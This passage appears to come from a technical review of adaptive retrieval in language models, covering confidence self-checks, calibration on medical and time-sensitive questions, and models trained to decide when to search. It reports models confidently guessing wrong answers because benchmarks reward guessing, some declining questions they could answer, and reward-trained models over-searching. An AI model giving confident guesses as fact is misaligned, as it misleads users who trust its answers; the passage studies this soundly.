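A penalty of 3 points therefore means that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and a penalty of 9 raises this to 90%. They tested equivalent instructions on the same four models. Without the consistency check, every model had a negative score at both penalties, which means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right at the lower penalty and fewer than 90% at the higher one. The error rate of exited answers therefore still has to be measured, even when the prompt sets a confidence threshold.

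The consistency check improved every model's score under the stated scoring rules, though it lowers plain accuracy. Benchmarks that used these rules would give developers a reason to adopt the check. The experiment doesn't show that changing the benchmarks would make future models better calibrated, because that would depend on how developers responded.

Scoring may not fully explain these errors. When a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer, it is not simply filling a gap in its knowledge. Developers facing much the same benchmarks have also built models that behave differently. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 57%, but gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, that share was 26%. The incentive argument predicts GPT-5.5's combination of high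 accuracy and frequent guessing, but Haiku's results show that a developer can choose a different balance between accuracy and guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as abstaining on most benchmarks. Some errors don't depend on missing documents. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

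### Error rates in current models

Developers' own reports show progress, but they rarely give the error rate of confident answers written without documents, which is needed to decide when a model can skip retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations in which people had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made factual errors and repeated the flagged ones substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason.

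The second measure is useful here because it tests whether the next model repeats a known falsehood. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they had produced errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The results also don't separate answers with web access from answers without it. In the HalluHard benchmark, which does compare the two, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

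*GPT-6 Astra Review*, a blog post, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement, but interpreting it depends on which questions were asked and whether the model could search. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Error rates also depend on whether they count claims or responses. According to Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The test prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The per-response rate is more relevant to a gate, which returns whole responses. At that rate, 4,000 exits would include 232 responses with a major error, while the per-claim rate would suggest only 32. The real number could be lower, because a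 gate selects the answers with the highest scores, or higher if the model had web access in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI also tested what happens when a task normally requires a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's final message left out the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. Readers can face the same difficulty when a system skips retrieval, because an answer from memory may look no different from one checked against a source unless the system labels it.

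## Does the self-check hold up on specialist and recent questions?

The self-check can fail completely on specialist questions, and on recent ones its reliability varies widely between models. On general factual questions, confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that closed-book accuracy on HotpotQA and Natural Questions fell steadily as the system accepted more uncertain answers. But a confidence threshold that works on trivia may not work when a doctor asks about a rare disease or a customer asks who runs a company now.

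### Medical questions of increasing difficulty

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the self-check was the first-token margin, here the gap between the two most likely options. When the system retrieved, the model read five documents from a collection of 10,000.

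| Question set | Options | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with retrieval | Rescues | Harms | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 23 | 17 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 3–10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 11 | 13 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 66 | 13 | 0.506 |

On the licensing exam, the margin ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but retrieval added only 2.4 points. On the specialist questions, retrieval added 11.2 points, and the margin ranked answers no better than chance. A gate that uses the margin on those questions is in effect skipping lookups at random, so if it skips half of them, it loses about half of the 11.2 points.

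The team then compared five scores on 200 of the specialist questions. The probability of the top option, the margin, the entropy and the model's stated confidence all had an AUROC of about 0.39, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.52. Sampling didn't help because the model tended to pick the same wrong option each time.

### Why rescaling can't repair the score

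She and colleagues tried to fix the margin with methods designed for scores that become unreliable on new kinds of questions. They count five strategies, but one of the five listed results is for the unchanged margin.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged margin | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
| Reverse the order | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.494 |
| Replace scores with stretched ranks | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
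| Weight by similarity to MedQA questions | 0.781 | 0.160 | 0.503 |
| Combine ranks and similarity | 0.781 | 0.892 | 0.507 |

Rescaling the scores, like recalibrating them, keeps them in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. Reversing the order raises an AUROC of 0.2 to 0.8, but it lowers one of 0.506 to 0.494.

A correction that changes the order in another way needs some information about which answers are right. The similarity method used a classifier to estimate how closely each question resembled the licensing exam. The classifier could distinguish the two exams, but this doesn't show which specialist questions the model will answer correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the same method ruined a score that had worked well.

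With every version of the margin, the most accurate threshold on the specialist questions was the one that retrieved every time.

### How much the specialist result shows

The ten-option format explains part of the low AUROC. Random guessing would get 50 of the 500 specialist questions right, and Qwen got 74. If Qwen could answer some questions and guessed the rest, it could answer about 27 and got the other 47 right by luck. A self-check can't separate lucky guesses from wrong ones, so even if it ranked those 27 answers above all the others, its AUROC would be only about 0.68. Lucky guesses are rarer when a model has to write its own answer, so a gate might work better on open-ended questions.

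Some of the published figures also disagree. For the margin on specialist questions, the AUROC is 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of three scores and 0.391 in the 200-question test. The small sample may explain some of the drop to 0.391. With about 30 right answers among 200, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so 0.391 is only weak evidence that confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers. The paper doesn't explain the 0.45. The counts of rescues and harms also don't quite match the accuracies. On the licensing exam, 23 rescues and 17 harms give a gain of 1.2 points, half the reported 2.4.

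The researchers also report that, in the 200-question test, random retrieval (19.4% accuracy) beat every gate (17.5–19.0%), while constant retrieval reached 27.0%. But they say they tried all thresholds up to the maximum and kept the best. At the maximum threshold, the margin gate almost always retrieves, so its best result should be close to 27.0%. The reported gate figures must come from some other threshold, which makes the comparison with random retrieval weak evidence.

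The documents came from MedQA's training set, so they matched the licensing exam but not the other two sets. The mismatch was deliberate, because a hospital's document collection may not match the questions its doctors ask. Retrieving from a specialist collection would probably correct more wrong answers.

They conclude that a system should retrieve by default when nobody has tested its confidence on the subject. That is reasonable for these questions, since retrieval harmed only 13 answers and even a perfect gate could beat constant retrieval by only about 2.6 points. But even with constant retrieval, the model answered 74% of the specialist questions wrong. A medical system with that error rate would need to abstain far more often, and the confidence score tested here couldn't be used to decide when.

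### Larger models and other medical tests

The team repeated the test on five much larger models, using stated confidence and 200 questions per set. Each cell gives closed-book accuracy, then AUROC.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
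| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |

Guessing can't explain these low specialist figures, because the calculation that gave a ceiling of 0.68 for the smaller model gives ceilings of 0.87 to 0.96 for these five. Qwen3.7-Plus kept some ability to rank its answers, but not enough to decide reliably when to skip retrieval.

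The pattern from the first experiment appears clearly in only three of the five models. Even on the licensing exam, Kimi's and DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at about chance level, although DeepSeek's figure is based on only eight wrong answers. The results support the claim that confidence is unreliable on specialist questions, but they omit these models' accuracy with retrieval, so they don't show whether retrieval helps most there.

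*Just how sure are you?* (2026) independently supports this result on the same benchmark, MedXpertQA. It used questions with images and two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters. With every method tested, the models' stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Training a model on medicine doesn't necessarily help. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compared Google's MedGemma-27B with the general model Gemma-3-27B on eight years of Spanish medical exams. The medical model was less confident and better calibrated, but its AUROC was nearly the same and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. *Mind the Gap* (2025) likewise found that accuracy, ranking and calibration often diverged across medical specialties, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

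However, confidence can still rank right answers above wrong ones on harder questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* compared right and wrong attempts only at questions of equal difficulty, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks of reasoning and agent tasks. A designer therefore has to test the score on the subject where it will be used. A guaranteed error rate needs the same test, because it holds only for questions like those used to certify it.

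### When the documents nearly always have the answer

In specialist work, the answer is often in a company's own documents. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested model confidence in a similar setting in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, and set their pass criteria before running the experiments. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two collections, one of technical documents and one of encyclopedia articles. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions from passages in both. The confidence score was the typical token probability of the model's closed-book answer, which it gave without retrieval.

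They tested two uses of the score, and both failed. The first was a policy that chose between the closed-book answer, the retrieved answer and abstaining. On Llama 3.1 8B, it met only two of the four criteria it had to meet. Under this policy, the model answered 81% of the questions on the technical documents and got 72.5% of those right. With constant retrieval, the model answered every question and got 80.6% right.

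The policy failed mainly because skipping retrieval could barely improve accuracy. The four models answered only 6–8% of the questions correctly from memory. The closed-book answer was right and the retrieved one wrong on just 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions, so even a perfect choice between the two would have beaten constant retrieval by at most half a percentage point. The confidence score's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.81, about as high as on general factual questions. But on the 3% of questions where Llama was most confident, its closed-book answers were right 42% of the time, compared with 81% for retrieval.

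The second use of confidence was to pick questions for further training. The system chose batches of 32 questions, partly by low confidence, and trained the model to reproduce the answers it gave when it had documents. To pass, a model had to beat both the same model without the extra training and one trained on a random batch. None of the four models beat both. In follow-up tests on three models, removing confidence from the selection never caused a detectable loss, and Gemma, which had failed with confidence included, passed without it.

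Lee and colleagues warn against counting both failures as evidence against the score. The first happened because, in that setting, even a perfect gate could gain almost nothing over always retrieving. Only the second is evidence against the score, most clearly for Gemma. They advise measuring how much a perfect gate could gain before building one.

They also fine-tuned the models on the documents, which might have made them better at judging their own answers. Ranking got worse for Llama and Gemma and stayed about the same for Qwen. But this is a weak test because the models hardly learned the material. Fine-tuning raised their closed-book scores by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

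Recomputing the token probabilities at a different temperature makes them more or less extreme and can change the order of the answers. It raised AUROC in at most five of 13 cases.

The ranking can also change during a conversation, so the score that works better on first answers may be the weaker one later. In *Not One Belief* (2026), likelihood had an AUROC of about 0.85 on the model's first answers, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.56. After another turn tried to persuade the model, likelihood fell to 0.63 and stated confidence rose to 0.73.

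### Events after training

A model's training data ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff. Ideally, confidence would collapse for anything later, and the gate would retrieve.

Some models decline nearly all questions about events after their training cutoff, but others try to answer most of them. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. They estimated each model's cutoff from the date when its accuracy dropped. After that date, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% and Grok-4 declined 77%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. GPT-OSS-120B scored an average of 0.19 out of 2 on these later questions, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

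A gate that skipped retrieval whenever the model attempted an answer would retrieve for nearly every recent question with GPT-4o, but for only about one in eight with Gemma 3 4B. A cautious model could also trigger retrieval for questions it may be able to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the two years before its estimated cutoff.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated financial facts, such as a month's inflation rate or a share price. The models chose among three or four values and labelled each answer as known or guessed. For each model, the researchers estimated the date after which its accuracy fell close to chance (about 27%).

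| Model | Claims to know, before that date | Right among disclaimed facts, before | Claims to know, after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 31% | 22% |

GPT-5 never labeled a fact from after its knowledge ended as known. A gate based on these labels would send all of those questions to retrieval, but it would also look up many earlier facts that GPT-5 could already pick out correctly. Llama's problem is more dangerous because its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it kept labeling facts as known up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Two smaller Qwen models labeled about 70% of all the facts as known and were right on only about 40% of those.

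These tests probably make self-checks look better than they would in ordinary use, because the dates in the questions are a strong clue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 488 questions about events after its cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. The model declined 147 and answered the other 341, getting 246 wrong. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the apparent date, rather than uncertainty, triggered the refusals.

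Token probabilities were little extra help in spotting errors. Across both periods, the typical token probability was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. The model is very small, and most reference answers for the later questions were unverified, but the lack of refusals on earlier questions doesn't depend on those reference answers.

New questions aren't always harder. On the 2025 Spanish medical exam, which the models may not have seen in training, all of them were at least as accurate as on older exams. For the two Qwen models, AUROC rose by about 0.08. Medical knowledge from before the training cutoff can still answer a new exam question, but it can't answer a question about a later event, such as who won an election. The 2025 questions may also have been easier, and one exam isn't enough to rule that out.

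### Facts that have changed

A changed fact is harder for the self-check to catch than a new event, because the model has already learned an old answer. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) built 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, and tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on them. For example, when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

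The models were generally less sure of outdated names than of correct ones, but the scores overlapped. Answer entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated names and 2.93 for names of people who had never held the post. At the entropy threshold the researchers chose, 55% of the outdated answers passed as confident. About 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer, so a much stricter threshold would still accept many of them.

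These averages come from small groups. Qwen 2.5 had the highest pass rate, 72%, but gave only 18 such answers. By the paper's classification rules, these answers also name people who had left the post before the model's training ended. The paper gives no separate figures for people who still held the post at that point, where a model's confidence would be most justified.

Elbadry and colleagues also report that confidence scores and probes for correctness did little or no better than chance at detecting changed facts, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. These figures understate how useful the signals would be for a gate, because the comparison group included wrong answers about unchanged facts, which a gate should also send to retrieval. The share of outdated answers that passed the threshold is the more relevant result.

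A probe trained to detect changed facts reached 0.83 to 0.95. The researchers then gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe almost always scored higher on the model with the earlier cutoff, so it was responding to what each model had learned and not just to the wording. The probe requires access to hidden states and labelled examples, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

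Common tests of confidence can miss outdated answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. Older benchmarks include questions about such claims, but their reference answers may be outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that reference answers did not match current facts for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. When the reference is outdated, an outdated closed-book answer can count as right and a correct retrieved answer as wrong, which makes skipping retrieval look safer than it is.

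## What happens when the model itself decides when to search?

The developer gives the model a search tool and instructions for using it, and the model can search once, several times or never. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way. An early exit here is an answer the model gives without calling the search tool. Unlike a fixed pipeline, this arrangement has no separate gate with an adjustable threshold. How often the model exits early depends on its training, its instructions and the wording of the question.

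### From improbable tokens to learned searches

The first systems that retrieved while writing still used an explicit signal. According to *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), FLARE searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold, and Self-RAG trains the model to write special marks that request retrieval. FLARE therefore needs token probabilities, and Self-RAG needs access to the model for further training.

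Search-R1 (2025) trains a model to use search without telling it which questions need a search. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The model reasons in writing and can write a search query at any point. The system runs the query and adds the documents to the text, and the model then searches again or answers. The final answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

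Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not discourage unnecessary searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a reward, and within 50 training steps it searched on almost every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also linked answer-only rewards to unnecessary tool calls. Rewards that also took tool use into account cut these calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, without lowering accuracy.

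### When a charge for searching makes guessing pay

A developer can discourage needless searches by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward each time it searches. As with the cost rule for a gate, a search then increases the average reward only if it raises accuracy by more than the penalty. The table applies this to three invented questions, with the average reward in the last five columns.

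| Question | Right from memory | Right after a search | Guess | Search, no charge | Search, charge 0.05 | Search, charge 0.40 | Search, 0.40 only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96% | 97% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Half-remembered | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

With no penalty for searching, searching always scores higher on average than guessing. A penalty of 0.05 makes guessing score higher only on the familiar question, which is what a developer would want. At 0.40, guessing scores higher on all three questions, including the unfamiliar one, where 90% of guesses are wrong. Applying the penalty only when the final answer is right makes searching score higher again on the unfamiliar question, but not on the half-remembered one.

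Tang and colleagues saw this happen when they used a fixed search penalty. Their model's searches dropped sharply, it became less accurate than with the answer-only reward, and training collapsed at around step 250. The right penalty also changes as the model learns. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%.

Their own method has the model attempt each training question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the method penalizes every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. In unclear cases, it applies no penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after the model has stopped improving under a reward based on the answer alone.

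The table gives averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B. StepSearch and HiPRAG are two other ways of training a model to search.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although memory was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

SAAS made less than half as many searches as HiPRAG, and its accuracy was about one point lower. It still searched on nearly half of the questions it could answer from memory. On Natural Questions, it scored 47.8% against HiPRAG's 56.0%, so some of the searches SAAS skipped were probably needed.

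Harder tasks may need the opposite incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a reward for searching only if the answer earns some credit, because a research task can require several differently worded queries. *SE-Search* (2026) discourages extra searches when the answer is right and encourages them when it is wrong.

### Needless and missing searches

Models trained to decide when to search sometimes look up facts they already know and sometimes skip searches they need. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues tested R1-Searcher and Search-R1, both based on Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining several facts. R1-Searcher could have answered 20.2% of its search queries from memory, and Search-R1 27.7%. When the models didn't search, 63% of R1-Searcher's steps and 34% of Search-R1's contained errors. Those error rates overstate how often the models should have searched, because some of the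 errors were in reasoning, which a search can't fix.

They then gave a smaller model credit for a correct answer only if it also wrote its search queries with enough confidence. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%.

The same model can search too much on one task and too little on another. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made unneeded tool calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On TruthfulQA, it skipped a needed call in 17.9% of cases and made an unneeded one in 13.2%. Some of these mistakes may be avoidable. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues trained small predictors on the hidden states of six open models, and the predictors predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the models did.

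In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested commercial products. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on common knowledge and 200 on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. The table shows how often each model searched. The last two columns split the news questions by whether they contained a time cue, such as "recent" or a year.

| Model | Common knowledge | News | News, time cue | News, no time cue |
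|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 62% | 66% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok chose well overall, but partly by reacting to time cues in the wording of the questions. Without a time cue, they skipped about one in five of the searches they needed. Mistral searched on only 39 news questions and got 38 of them right. On the other 152 it abstained 90 times, answered 42 correctly and answered 20 wrongly, so about a third of its answers without a search were wrong. That share would probably be higher if the model had to write its own answers, because many of the questions could be guessed from the multiple-choice options.

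The comparison between products is rough because Claude's figures depend on an unverified way of detecting searches and GPT-5 mini, unlike the others, was not told to search only for current or obscure facts.

Even facts from before a model's training cutoff can be worth looking up. Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about such facts in *Look It Up*, whose current version reports tests from August 2026. Allowing up to two searches raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%.

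Kale also reports how accurate the models were when they chose to answer without searching, which is the most important measure for an early exit. GPT-5 mini was right 94.3% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78.6% of the time, so about 6% and 21% of their early exits gave wrong answers. With search switched off, the two models got only 52% and 41% of all the questions right, so both were much better than chance at choosing when to skip a search.

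Search can also make a model more likely to answer when it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell by about 6 percentage points. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average drop for the other eight was about 2.5 points.

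### What outsiders can see

Assistants differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. A judge model scored the factual accuracy of the replies out of 5.

| Model | Searched | Score with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
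| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Searching improved factual accuracy for every model except Claude. Amani and colleagues conclude from the last column that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But the prompts that models answered without searching may have been easier, and the team didn't test whether forcing a search would have improved those replies. The scores are also rough, since the judge came within one point of human ratings on only 67% of the 30 replies sampled.

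According to Kale, developers' documentation suggests that the models assess internally whether a search would improve the response. This description gives no threshold or error rate. More detailed instructions are known mainly from system prompts that outsiders extracted and published.

Amani and colleagues used such copies to swap the search instructions of three OpenAI models. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions affect how often a model searches, but its training seems to have a larger effect.

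An outsider can often see that the model searched, which queries it used and which pages came back, but can't see its confidence or hidden reasoning. Even the record of whether a search took place can be wrong. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had to discard their results on Gemini's searches because their code had marked every reply as a search.

A model can search for one part of an answer and still write another part from memory, which can let unchecked errors through. In the replies Amani and colleagues examined, at least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned or the reply cited, so they probably came from memory. In ChatGPT's replies, these claims scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims directly followed by a supporting citation.

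### Retrieval during reasoning

Guo and colleagues put a gate back, but inside the reasoning. Their system, REALM-Retrieve, uses a small classifier to divide a model's written reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens. At the end of each step it calculates

uncertainty = 0.40 × stated uncertainty + 0.35 × entity uncertainty + 0.25 × disagreement

The stated part comes from asking the model how sure it is of its current conclusion. The entity part measures how clearly the document collection covers the people, places and things named in the step. To measure disagreement, the system samples three alternative continuations at critical steps. A small trained network then decides whether to retrieve, based on the combined score, the reasoning so far and any earlier retrievals. If it retrieves, the model continues from that step with the new passages.

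The entity part queries the document collection, so this is not purely a self-check. The published retrieval counts must leave those queries out, since a typical MuSiQue question has almost nine steps but the reported count is fewer than two retrievals.

The table gives results on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with F1 as a percentage.

| Method | F1 | Retrievals per question | Seconds |
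|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One retrieval before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| IRCoT (retrieves after each sentence) | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

On HotpotQA it scored 71.8 with 1.9 retrievals, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 69.7 with 1.7. The best evidence that the signal works is a test that replaced it with random scores. The number of retrievals stayed at 1.8, but F1 on MuSiQue fell to 62.7, so using the signal to choose when to retrieve had added 8.5 points.

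The failure analysis is less complete because it leaves out steps that needed a retrieval and didn't get one. Guo and colleagues attribute all 847 failed questions to documents that lacked the answer (43%), retrievals that interrupted useful exploration (31%) or poor queries (26%). Yet at the chosen threshold, the system has a recall of 0.81, so it misses about a fifth of the retrievals it should make.

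### Errors that later steps build on

A missed retrieval does more damage in a chain of steps than in a single answer. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the task is to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model recalled the year, 1989, with little uncertainty, so the system didn't look it up. If the model had been equally sure of a wrong year, later searches could have correctly identified the director of the wrong film.

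Something similar may have happened anyway. The model chose *Driving Miss Daisy*, a 1989 film that received the award in March 1990, but *Rain Man* won in 1989. The system retrieved twice without changing its interpretation of the year, and the paper counts the answer as correct.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes five steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%, and all five must be right. The run's chance of success depends on how the errors are related: 59% if they are independent (0.9⁵), 90% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two occur in the same run.

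Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over all runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long runs, and it reports the same pattern for three ways of asking for confidence.

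There is little evidence yet that a confidence gate fixes this. *Confidence-Gated RAG for Adaptive Retrieval in Sequential Agents* combines agreement, contradictions and the risk to dependent steps into a score that determines whether an agent retrieves, acts or replans. On 20 cloud-configuration tasks, the gated agent did best on a loose measure of completion and retrieved much less than an agent that always retrieved. By a strict measure, the agents succeeded on 0–2% of tasks with keyword search and at most 7% with a better retriever. The retrievers rarely found the right documents, so the test is weak evidence about the gate.

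Knowing when to stop searching is also hard. In Chhikara's HotpotQA test, Mistral's accuracy was 66.6% after one batch of passages, 66.4% after two and 83.0% after three. The other two models showed the same pattern. An agent that stopped because its second search hadn't helped would have missed the gain from the third. However, Chhikara arranged the passages in advance, and real searches may not follow this pattern.

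However, more searching does not always help. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 search calls, while the least accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, made 33. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), only 22.8% of failures occurred because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. More often, the agent mishandled evidence or candidate answers it already had. Agents rarely stopped after going wrong, and they wasted nearly half of their compute.

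Memory can make an early error even harder to correct. Many agents compress earlier conclusions into short notes and discard the original text, so they can't check the notes against it later. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that this compression can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement of fact. In all five models tested, a single wrong note then led to confident errors in every later step. The paper recommends against basing important decisions on a single remembered claim, because the agent needs a second source to tell a true note from a false one.

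## What can catch confident errors without retrieving for every question?

No known check catches every confident error without a lookup, but several catch some. Suppose again that a system returns 4,000 answers a day without retrieval and 200 of them are wrong. All 200 passed the self-check, so catching them requires information that the confidence score doesn't contain.

### Rules that ignore confidence

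A designer can require retrieval for certain kinds of question, however confident the model is. Dates and exact figures are obvious candidates because the four-phase pipeline beat the plain model most often on those. So are medicine and other high-stakes fields where nobody has tested the self-check. The system can apply such a rule from the question alone, without first writing a closed-book draft. D in the break-even rule therefore falls almost to zero, so nearly any skipped lookup saves time.

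The best-known rule is to retrieve only when a question's subject is obscure. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested it in *When Not to Trust Language Models* using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they wrote on 16 kinds of fact. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller models got about 15% of those 4,000 right, so size had helped little with obscure facts. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects and sometimes misled the larger models on popular ones. Retrieving only below a popularity threshold improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

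Later results are less encouraging. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested 27 features of the question and its subject, including popularity, on the same six datasets and small Llama model as Moskvoretskii and colleagues. A classifier trained on popularity retrieved for 15% of questions in TriviaQA and 84–100% in the other five datasets. It was about as accurate as never retrieving on TriviaQA, and about as accurate as always retrieving on the other datasets except 2WikiMultiHopQA. The classifier had mostly learned which policy suited each dataset and did little to pick out the individual questions that needed retrieval.

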